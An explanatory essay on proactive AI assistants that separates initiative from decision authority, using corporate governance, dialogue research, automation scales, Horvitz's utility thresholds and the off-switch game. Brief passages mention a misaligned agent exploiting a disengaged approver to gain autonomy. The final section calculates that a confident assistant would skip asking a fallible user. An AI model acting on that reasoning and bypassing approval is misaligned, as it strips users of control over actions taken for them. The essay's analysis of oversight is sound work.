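# Separating initiative from decision authority in proactive AI assistants

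## Initiative and decision authority as two separate powers

A proactive assistant is an AI system that chooses for itself when to offer help and with what. Earlier chatbots mostly waited for a question. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that raises matters the user has not asked about. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, presented it as help for people who do not think to ask, or do not know how, according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025). OpenAI followed a year later with dots, its always-on agents. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2 December 2026) announced their extension to Plus subscribers worldwide and described them as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask".

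A proactive assistant could spend money, send messages or change records without being asked. One proposal for keeping it safe is to let it start tasks freely but leave every final decision to the user. This separates initiative from decision authority, whereas a person acting alone normally has both.

Initiative is the power to raise a matter, interrupt, or begin preparing work without being asked. Decision authority is the right to decide whether to take a proposed action. A proposal is an action that the assistant suggests to the user and does not carry out until the user approves it. Users can approve actions case by case, or approve a class of actions in advance, as when someone tells a bank to pay every electricity bill under a set amount.

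Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported a case from September 2026 in which a freelancer testing dots early had forgotten to bill a publication for his work. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. The agent took the initiative throughout, but the freelancer kept the authority to decide whether the invoice was sent.

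The two powers can fall to the user and the assistant in four ways:

| | The user settles it | The assistant settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts it | A freelancer asks for a draft invoice, reads it and sends it. | A freelancer asks for a train to Leeds on Friday and leaves the assistant to pick and buy the ticket. |
| The assistant starts it | The assistant finds the unbilled work, prepares the invoice and waits for a yes. | The assistant finds two calls in the same hour, moves one of them and tells the freelancer afterwards. |

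Initiative and decision authority are also separate outside software. A waiter who suggests dessert takes initiative but has no authority over the order. Judges have the authority to decide cases, though in most courts they can't initiate them.

The freelancer decided to travel and asked for a train ticket, but the assistant chose the 8.15 at the full fare. Who decides therefore depends on which decision is meant, and the same is true of the invoice. The freelancer decides whether to send it after the assistant has chosen the amount, due date and wording, all of which stand unless the freelancer changes them.

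### Four steps of a decision

Economists had a practical reason to separate these powers. The managers of a large corporation think up and run projects mostly with other people's money, and in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how such organisations survive. They divided a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing ways to use resources and structure contracts, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying out the ratified proposals, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved. Because the same people usually initiate and implement, Fama and Jensen group those two steps as "decision management", and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

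Their hypothesis is that where the people who manage decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give control of those decisions to somebody else. Owners do not keep all four steps themselves because much of what matters to a decision is "specific information", which is detailed and costly to pass from one person to another. It costs less to let whoever has that information propose decisions and carry them out. Separate ratification and monitoring then limit what those people can do with their position.

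In small firms, where one person has nearly all the relevant knowledge, splitting the four steps costs more than it saves, so that person takes all of them and also bears the risk. A freelancer, the extreme case, spots the unpaid work, decides to bill for it, writes the invoice, checks that the money arrived, and loses money if any of this goes undone. A proactive assistant adds a second party to this one-person firm. It initiates and implements, its record of the inbox may be better than the owner's memory, and it loses nothing if the invoice is wrong. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, ratification and monitoring should then stay with the owner.

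The analogy supports the proposal less than it first seems to. Fama and Jensen pair ratification with monitoring, but an "approve" button provides only ratification. A board that approved every project and never checked the results would be doing half its job. Fama and Jensen also claim only that separation keeps the costs of conflicting interests low enough for the organisation to survive, not that it eliminates them. Those costs include the output lost because full enforcement would be too expensive.

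Fama and Jensen's argument also gives a reason why users might not keep the two powers separate. They expect owners to delegate control when the knowledge it requires is scattered, and most shareholders of large corporations do so because they aren't qualified for a role in decisions. A freelancer who no longer follows his own bookkeeping is in much the same position, and the easiest course for him is to let the assistant ratify its own proposals as well.

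### Leading the talk and leading the task

Dialogue researchers wanted computers that could hold a conversation in which either side might take the lead, so they had to define leading. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) applied a few simple rules to 1,862 turns of recorded conversation. Whoever makes an assertion, gives a command or asks a question controls that part of the conversation, unless the remark is only a response to the other party. A prompt such as "uh-huh" leaves control with the listener. Control passes when the leader gives it up, by using a prompt or repeating what both already know, or when the other party interrupts and takes it.

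The expert controlled 60% of the turns in a radio phone-in about personal finance, 51% in calls to a software help line, and 91% in two sets of dialogues about assembling a plastic water pump. Walker and Whittaker attribute the difference to who held the relevant information: the pump experts needed none from their apprentices, whereas callers seeking advice had facts that the adviser lacked. Although the finance adviser led most of the turns, the caller still decided what to do with the savings. In the pump dialogues, the expert both led and decided, and the apprentice carried out instructions. The share of turns that the expert controlled therefore does not show who had the authority to decide.

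The same work also supports giving an assistant initiative. Walker and Whittaker hold that a listener who believes a statement is false, or that a plan will not work, has to interrupt, and that the interruption contributes to the joint work. By that standard, an assistant that had the missing invoice in its records and didn't mention it would be a poor partner. Ferguson and Allen (2005) use the example of an office, where everyone has worked with somebody who had to be told everything, and say that a good assistant must take initiative as well as respond to other people's.

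Raising a problem is a smaller step than proposing what to do about it. Chu-Carroll and Brown's *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* illustrates the difference with a student who wants to take a natural language processing course to meet a seminar requirement and asks an adviser for the instructor's name. If the adviser only gives the name, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser replies that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes the "dialogue initiative", the lead in what the two are talking about. If the adviser also recommends taking distributed programming for the requirement and auditing the original course, the adviser takes the "task initiative" as well, because the reply proposes actions, but the student still signs up for the courses.

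An assistant that tells the freelancer "you have not billed the March article" takes only the dialogue initiative, while one that asks "shall I send this invoice?" takes both the dialogue and the task initiative. The second assistant also prepared the invoice before asking, which a transcript would not show. Initiative in a proactive assistant is therefore broader than either kind in the dialogue literature, which deals with conversation.

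In practice, one party often leads the dialogue while the other leads the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of planning dialogues about rail freight, in which one party played the manager and the other the system. In 26% of the turns, the system led the dialogue while the manager led the task. The opposite split occurred in four turns. Coders did not always agree on the labels, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, three coders reached 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown cite 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. They attribute the low agreement partly to skewed data, since the manager led the task in 96% of turns and the statistic is unreliable in such cases. Still, if coders reading a transcript disagree about whether a remark proposes an action, a rule that allowed an assistant to inform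 but not to propose would be hard to apply.

By 1999 the field called its aim mixed-initiative interaction. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, describes this as a flexible way of working in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most suitable time. Marti Hearst, who introduced the essays, presented it as a way to move past the dispute between advocates of total automation and advocates of user control. The essays also distinguish levels of mixed initiative, which *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, by Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, illustrates with telephone pizza orders. At the basic level, unsolicited reporting, a party offers information out of turn, as when the system asks what size and the caller says sausage. At a higher level, a party opens a side conversation, for instance to clear up a misunderstanding.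 At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate who should lead.

What the levels measure is in dispute. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that even who has the initiative at a given moment can be contentious, while *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2021) treats initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue. On any of these readings, the levels rank how far a participant leads the dialogue, which is separate from who decides. In the simplest of the pizza calls, the system asks every question and has the initiative from its greeting onwards, but the caller decides on the order by saying yes when the system reads it back.

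The safety proposal departs from this tradition in one respect, which is that the user always keeps the decision. Jiang and Arkin (2015) quote Allen's view that, in the most general case, the parties' roles are not fixed in advance and the parties negotiate them as they work. The proposal leaves the lead open to negotiation in the same way. Its fixed assignment of the decision is closer to the engineering scales of automation, which rank how much of a decision a machine performs.

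### The safety claim and what it assumes

The argument for this arrangement is that an assistant that may only propose actions can do no harm the user has not accepted. Companies make versions of this claim to their customers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) assured users that they were always in control and that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", which covers permissions, reviewing actions and approvals. Part of the design is technical. Riley notes that an agent looking for unassigned work has only read access to its owner's apps.

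The argument behind the claim is short. An assistant does harm by acting. It acts only on what the user has approved. To approve an action is to accept what comes of it. So whatever harm follows, the user has accepted it. (The client who gets an inflated bill has accepted nothing, and the claim does not cover him. It is about the user's consent and is compatible with a user who consents to something bad.)

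The weak point is the step from "approved" to "accepted". Approval is an event, a click or a word, and a developer can build software that refuses to send an invoice without one. Acceptance is a state of the user's mind. For the one to amount to the other, several things have to be true:

- The user sees what matters. The freelancer has to see the amount and the recipient, and also that the contract allowed a late fee which the invoice leaves out.
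- The user understands it. A line about reverse-charge VAT may be in full view and mean nothing to the person approving it.
- The user judges it. If the invoice is the thirtieth request of the morning, the yes may be a reflex.
- The user can refuse. There has to be a no that costs little and that the assistant treats as an answer, so that the same invoice does not come back every day until the freelancer gives in.
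- Nothing happens before the answer. An assistant that writes to the client for a purchase-order number, so as to have the invoice ready, has already told the client that a bill is on its way.

The last of these is harder to satisfy than it looks, because preparation is also a kind of action and asking for approval already takes some of the user's attention. Product descriptions can also easily blur the line between preparing and acting. One everyday use that OpenAI lists for dots is noticing that the price of a television the user bought has since dropped by $300, checking the shop's price-match policy, and starting a refund request "once you approve". Another is spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping rearrange the shifts. The second description does not mention approval, although it is difficult to rearrange people's shifts without writing to them.

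## Where levels-of-automation scales place the proposal and the decision

An assistant that needs the user's approval to send a refund request does less of the deciding than one that may rearrange a volunteer rota on its own. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT published a ten-level scale that ranks such differences, designed for people operating undersea machines remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the levels for automation in general. The table applies each level to the freelancer's unbilled March article.

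| Level | What the machine does | The unbilled article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The freelancer works out what to do and does it. |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The assistant lists billing now, billing with a late fee, adding the sum to April's invoice and writing it off. |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | It offers billing now or adding the sum to April's invoice. |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends billing now, and the freelancer sends the invoice. |
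| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the invoice after a yes. |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the invoice at five o'clock unless the freelancer stops it. |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | It sends the invoice and reports that it has. |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | It sends the invoice and explains if the freelancer enquires. |
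| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it chooses to | It sends the invoice and may or may not mention it. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It runs the billing as it sees fit. |

An assistant that leaves every final decision to the user works at level 5 or below. If the freelancer is in bed with flu and doesn't respond, the assistant sends no invoice at those levels, but from level 6 upwards it sends the invoice anyway. Where he has a veto, the freelancer can stop the invoice, but only if he is paying attention.

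Approval in advance has no obvious place on the scale. A standing instruction to pay electricity bills looks like level 5, because the customer has approved the payments. But each payment is made automatically and appears on the statement afterwards, as at level 7. The level depends on whether "the decision" means the standing instruction or the individual payment.

Researchers also differ over who makes the decision when a person approves a system's proposal. Endsley and Kiris proposed a shorter scale in 1995, which MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises in a review of aviation automation. In the scale's "decision support" mode, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. In the next mode up, the system decides and acts, and the human only concurs. On that reading, a freelancer who approves an invoice prepared by the assistant keeps decision authority, but he is agreeing to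 the assistant's decision without making one of his own.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages, each of which a machine can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Acquiring information means sensing and filtering it, and analysing it means combining the pieces into an assessment or a forecast. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal reading, turn several readings into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. A doctor can accept a fully automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment unaided.

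The ten levels mostly describe the choosing stage, but the invoice assistant is highly automated well before then. It reads the freelancer's mail, calendar and contracts all day, filters out what it considers irrelevant, and works out on its own that a newspaper ran an article in March that nobody has billed for. At the choosing stage, it suggests one invoice for a certain amount and sends it only after the freelancer says yes.

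The freelancer's approval therefore comes after two stages in which he took no part. If the assistant misread the contract, he gets an invoice for the wrong sum and can catch the mistake only by going back to the contract. Even an assistant that needs approval for everything it does can carry out all of the analysis without the user.

### What one scale hides

The assistant acts at level 7 both when it buys the train ticket the freelancer asked for and when it moves one of his clashing calls unasked, as long as it tells him afterwards. The scale classifies actions by who decides and does not account for who initiated them, because it covers only what happens once there is a decision to make.

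The four stages capture initiative slightly better, since a machine that flags an abnormal reading has raised an issue. But they measure how much of the sensing the machine does, regardless of who asked for it. A spelling checker that runs on command has the same profile as one that underlines words as the writer types, although only the second interrupts the writer.

The lower levels also look safer than they are. At level 3 the person still chooses, but from a list that the machine has already shortened. The assistant in the table dropped the late fee between levels 2 and 3, so the freelancer could choose from the remaining options and never learn that he was owed more. Even level 2 works only if someone can say what a complete list contains. That may be possible for the settings of a valve, but it is much harder for the ways a freelancer might respond to a client who hasn't paid, which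 include calling the editor and never writing for the newspaper again.

### When automation works and when it fails

A scale of this kind describes how work is divided between people and machines, but it takes experiments to find out whether people fare worse as the machine's share grows. Much of the argument is about a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and three co-authors. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises its result as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but leads people to do worse when it fails. The "lumberjack" in the title comes from a saying that higher trees fall harder.

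Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level, a later stage or both. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for manual performance after the automation failed, across nine.

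The other two results were weaker. As automation rose, operators' situation awareness (how well they knew the state of the system) fell, with an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments, although two found the reverse. Their reported workload also fell, with an average of −0.24 across 12 experiments, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two of the experiments found that workload rose.

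The trade-off was much steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared conditions before and after that change, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and lose track when a machine chooses for them. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments supplied a figure for it.

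The same distinction applies to a proactive assistant. Telling a freelancer "you have not billed the March article" is analysis, while asking "shall I send this invoice?" proposes an action the assistant has chosen, even though the freelancer makes the final decision. If the result carries over, an assistant that only reported gaps would leave him better able to do his own billing if it stopped working, but it would save him less time.

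When approving proposals, the freelancer has more to fear from an assistant that works smoothly but proposes the wrong amount than from one that stops working and leaves the freelancer to take over. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, address wrong proposals more directly.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also compares automation that informs with automation that acts. In its experiment, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other, and left the student to judge and act. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher, and recorded the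 change in a log. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. The students with the highlighting resolved those missed conflicts faster.

That fits the lumberjack pattern, but the more automated version acted at level 7, without the controller's approval. The experiment did not test an intermediate arrangement, in which the machine picks an aircraft to move and waits for the controller to agree.

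### The case against levels

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that any of this helps people who design complex systems. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. In those four, airline pilots showed the expected gain in routine performance, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, one group of military personnel also showed no effect, and another military group did worse with more automation. They remark that the levels would presumably predict better without these four experiments, though only for tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

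They also report that, according to a US aviation working group, several airlines began with policies that defined the levels rigidly, then gave them up. Pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions separately, in combinations that do not fit a single ranked scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, when a speaker asked whether anybody there found the levels useful, nobody said yes. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

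The airlines' difficulty would be worse with an assistant, because the same assistant might send payment reminders by itself, ask before each invoice and have no access to the bank account. A single level would average over these differences, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the user would see the next email before it was sent.

David Kaber, whose paper Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, defends the levels as handy and as the best that researchers can offer designers until something replaces them. He would like finer-grained models, and he cites the levels of driving automation as a sign that industry finds the idea useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, the concept itself may be at fault, and if so, more detail won't fix it. They add that the driving standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although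 both intervene in how a car moves.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the disputed predictions in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

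Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant. The computerised procedure guide, which was the automation under study, went on working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important. A crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings did show more trouble with being "out of the loop" as automation rose.
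- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure.

The valve seems the most damaging of these. A fault-management aid that does not itself fail could well improve how people manage faults. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues call the question open for real workplaces and admit that the meta-analysis lacked studies of practising operators.

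Billing is probably one of the less disputed cases. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple work, and a freelancer checking an invoice is doing fairly simple work without a reactor crew's training. The comparison is limited, though, because the students and crews already had the task in front of them when the automation began to help, whereas the freelancer may have forgotten that the article existed.

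### Schemes for AI agents

Newer schemes describe software agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. It names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

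At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and gets help from the agent on demand, such as suggestions for search terms. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who comments on the agent's plan and drafts but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature on something consequential. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

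A user who moves from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) keeps the final decision but can lose much of their say in what is proposed. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. A level 4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points, asks the user to confirm, and offers other formats if the user declines.

The invoice assistant fits both level 1 and level 4. Feng and colleagues allow a level 1 agent to suggest actions unasked if it waits for the user's approval before executing them, as this one does. But the assistant also found, planned and finished the work alone and needs only the freelancer's approval, which makes the freelancer an approver at level 4. The user gives approval at both levels, but the levels differ in how much of the thinking the user did beforehand. A promise that the user will approve every action doesn't specify how much that is.

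Feng and colleagues do not treat approval as a guarantee either. They ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and how a misaligned agent might use a disengaged user to gain more autonomy. In discussing safety frameworks, they conclude that an agent that needs a simple approval before earning money carries similar risks to one that can earn it entirely by itself.

This scheme has no separate scale for initiative. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the first request, so it covers only what happens after a request. In their proposed test for autonomy, an evaluator likewise starts by giving the agent a set task with no help, then increases user involvement until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level, and looking for tasks nobody had set would not change that level.

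Other researchers classify systems by initiative and leave out decision rights. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) groups proactive systems by what governs their initiative. Anticipatory systems predict what a person will need next, mixed-initiative systems regulate who should contribute, when and how strongly, and autonomous systems commit to a goal and pursue it over many steps. If the freelancer knows that his assistant is anticipatory, he knows why it brought up the March article, but not whether it will send the invoice.

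*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) treats initiative and decision authority separately. Two of the five dimensions in its scheme correspond closely to them. The other three concern which task the agent helps with, how far ahead it looks and when it does the processing.

The activation trigger is whatever prompts the agent to look for useful work, which can be a request the user has already made, an outside event, or the agent's own review. Intervention depth has three settings. At "prepare", the agent gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything. At "suggest", it shows the user the work for review, and at "execute", it acts without further confirmation.

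Any trigger can go with any depth. The freelancer might ask for April's invoice, and the assistant might notice while drafting it that March is missing. The newspaper's accounts department might write that its books close on Friday, or the assistant might go through the old mail at night. In each case, the assistant could put an invoice in a folder without telling the freelancer, ask for approval, or send it. Moving from the accounts department's letter to the nightly review changes who took the initiative but not who holds authority, and the ten-level scale would not register that change.

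The separate setting for preparation is useful because the older scales have no clear place for an assistant that has done the work without telling anyone. Oh and colleagues use "preparation" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, limiting it to work that applies no changes, which excludes writing to the client for a purchase-order number.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether agents that do good work tend to stop at the right depth. They ran 23 combinations of language model and surrounding software through ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, with simulated users who preferred different depths for different tasks. How well an agent did the work correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well it matched the preferred depth. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the outcome was correct, and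 returning to the right depth did not necessarily restore it. The human study was small and used described scenarios, but it suggests that people care who makes a decision even when they have no complaint about the result.

Because the scheme's settings are independent, the depth can vary on its own. The safety proposal would hold it at "suggest" for every trigger, whereas Oh and colleagues want it to vary with the user's stated preferences, earlier delegation and the agent's own estimate of how much the user trusts it. In one of their examples, a developer explicitly lets the agent edit test code by itself but reviews every change to the application. When the user hasn't stated such a limit, the agent has to estimate it, and an assistant that overestimates a freelancer's trust will send the invoice without asking him.

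## How an assistant decides whether to act, ask or stay silent

The freelancer has said nothing about the March article, so the assistant has to guess whether he wants to bill for it now. It can stay silent, ask him, or send the invoice, and any of these could be a mistake. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies decision theory to this kind of choice. For each option, the assistant multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total.

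### The two thresholds

The assistant first estimates p, the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence it can see. Here the goal is to bill for the March article now, and the evidence is a contract, a published article and no invoice. The assistant also needs a value between 0 and 1 for each combination of what it does and what the user wants. Horvitz gives no standard figures, so the values in this table are illustrative.

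| | He wants to bill now | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stays silent | 0.4 | 1 |
| The assistant asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The assistant sends the invoice | 1 | 0 |

Staying silent scores 0.4 when he wants to bill, because he may still remember to do it himself. Sending an unwanted invoice scores 0, for example because he may have promised the editor to waive the fee. A question takes a little of his time if he wants the invoice and more if he doesn't, since the assistant has then interrupted him for nothing.

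Horvitz first compares acting with not acting, which leaves four outcomes. Their expected utilities are:

- Sending: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Silence: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

Sending and staying silent have the same expected value at p = 0.625, so an assistant with only those two options should send when p is higher. In general, the threshold is a / (a + b), where a is the user's loss if the assistant acts on a goal he doesn't have, and b is his gain if it acts on one he does have. Here a is 1 and b is 0.6.

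Asking adds a third line:

- Asking: p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.1p

Asking is better than staying silent when 0.8 + 0.1p is greater than 1 − 0.6p, which happens above p = 0.29. Sending is better than asking when p is greater than 0.8 + 0.1p, which happens above p = 0.89. These two thresholds replace the single one at 0.625, and the assistant should ask when p falls between them.

Asking is the best choice for some values of p only if questions disturb the user little. At p = 0.625, sending and silence are both worth 0.625, and asking is worth about 0.86. If the freelancer were in the middle of an interview and the interruption lowered the value of asking by a further 0.24, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant would switch directly from silence to sending as p rose.

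Horvitz expects the values to change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the assistant fails to help. It also falls when the screen is larger, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is doing.

### LookOut

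Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. Microsoft demonstrated LookOut in a national television commercial in 1998, according to the company's page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. It used a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes of example, initially trained on about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 irrelevant ones. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was middling, LookOut asked the user first. In one mode, it did this through an animated character that spoke aloud and listened for "yes", "sure" or "go away". If the probability was high, LookOut worked out the date and time and filled in an appointment without asking. If it couldn't find a definite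 time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month.

LookOut also had a model of when to speak. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay rose with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut followed this pattern in timing its offers. If the user ignored a question, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut stored a message as relevant if the user turned to the calendar soon after reading it, and used these examples to retrain its classifier.

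LookOut's "action" was mild by the standards of today's assistants. It put a draft appointment on the screen, which the user could edit before saving. A wrong guess wasted a few seconds and added some clutter. In the safety proposal's terms, even this "action" was only initiative, because the user still decided whether the appointment went into the calendar. An invoice sent by mistake reaches the client, so the value of acting wrongly is much lower, and the same equations give a much higher threshold for acting.

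### The price of withholding authority

The safety proposal removes the option of sending. Below p = 0.89, the freelancer loses nothing, because the assistant would have asked or stayed silent anyway. Above it, the assistant has to ask even though sending would have been better. At p = 0.95, sending is worth 0.95 and asking 0.895, so the freelancer loses 0.055 by withholding authority over a decision that the assistant would probably have got right. In this example, the loss above the threshold is 0.9p − 0.8, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 when the assistant is certain.

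That calculation assumes the assistant's estimate is accurate. Suppose the freelancer wants the invoice sent in only 70% of the cases where the assistant puts p at 0.95. Sending is then worth 0.70 on average and asking 0.87, so the rule leaves him better off by an average of 0.17 per case. He loses a little from the rule when the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, and gains more when it is overconfident. With these values, he benefits from the rule whenever the true frequency is below 0.89.

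Calibration is still a practical difficulty. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a language-model assistant around a rule much like Horvitz's. It estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer, and speaks only if the second reaches a threshold:

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

The assistant decides whether to offer help by estimating how likely the user is to need it and to accept it, and by comparing how bad a false alarm would be with how bad failing to help would be. If the two errors are equally bad, an assistant that is certain the user needs help speaks when the chance of acceptance is at least 50%. If it puts the chance of need at 10%, it speaks only when the chance of acceptance is at least 91%. On the 233 test clips of ProactiveBench, a collection of recorded user activity, 23% of the trained system's offers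 were false alarms, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024.

But when Fu and colleagues tested thresholds in isolation, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than one that varied with need. The fixed threshold reached 81% and the varying one 70% on F1, a score that combines the share of offers that were right with the share of needs the assistant met. They attribute this to poorly calibrated estimates of need, which the varying threshold relies on.

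*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats authorisation as a limit on which options an assistant may consider. The assistant can stay silent, ask, assist (for example with a draft that the user can reject) or act. It first discards any option that the user has not authorised or that carries too much risk of serious harm, then picks the most valuable of the rest. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the value of acting without permission, but a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty.

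They also keep a record of permissions separate from the assistant's guesses about the user. Only an explicit grant, revision or withdrawal of permission changes the record. If the freelancer has approved forty invoices in a row, the assistant may raise its estimate that he will approve the next one, but it has no more right to send that invoice than before.

### The off-switch game

Horvitz's model gives asking a fixed value, regardless of the quality of the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses how much the answer is worth. The paper studies whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but its game also describes an assistant that makes a proposal and waits.

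*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models a robot that moves first. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Because the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, both receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

Suppose the assistant has drafted a stiff payment reminder to the newspaper. With probability 0.6 the reminder gets the freelancer his money, which is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it offends an editor he depends on, which is worth −20. The freelancer knows the editor and can tell which it will be. The assistant has these options:

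- Send the reminder: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask a freelancer who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 6 more than the best alternative because the freelancer approves only the good reminders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the human judges perfectly, proposing an action and waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. A refusal is useful to the robot as evidence that the action would have done harm.

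Now suppose the freelancer gets it wrong 20% of the time. He approves 80% of the good reminders and 20% of the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. With an error rate of e, the value is 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. It reaches zero at e = 3/7, about 43%, and above that rate asking is worse than saying nothing. Each extra percentage point of wrong approvals lowers the value by 0.08, compared with 0.06 for wrong refusals.

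If he approves everything, asking is worth −2, the same as sending without permission. An assistant that cared about his interests and knew this would not propose the reminder. He would still have the formal right to refuse, but the only effective check on a bad reminder would be the assistant's choice to stay silent.

People may make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who approves an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β makes the human's choices more random. With β = 10, the freelancer refuses 27% of the good reminders but approves only 12% of the bad ones, which makes asking worth about 3.4.

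### A confident assistant and a fallible user

Silence was the alternative to asking because sending the reminder had a negative expected value. If the assistant instead estimates a 0.9 probability of a good outcome, with the same stakes, the alternative is to send. Sending is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, and asking is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the freelancer's error rate. If he errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 6.8, so an assistant free to choose would send the reminder without asking him. It would do the same at any error rate above 2/11, about 18%.

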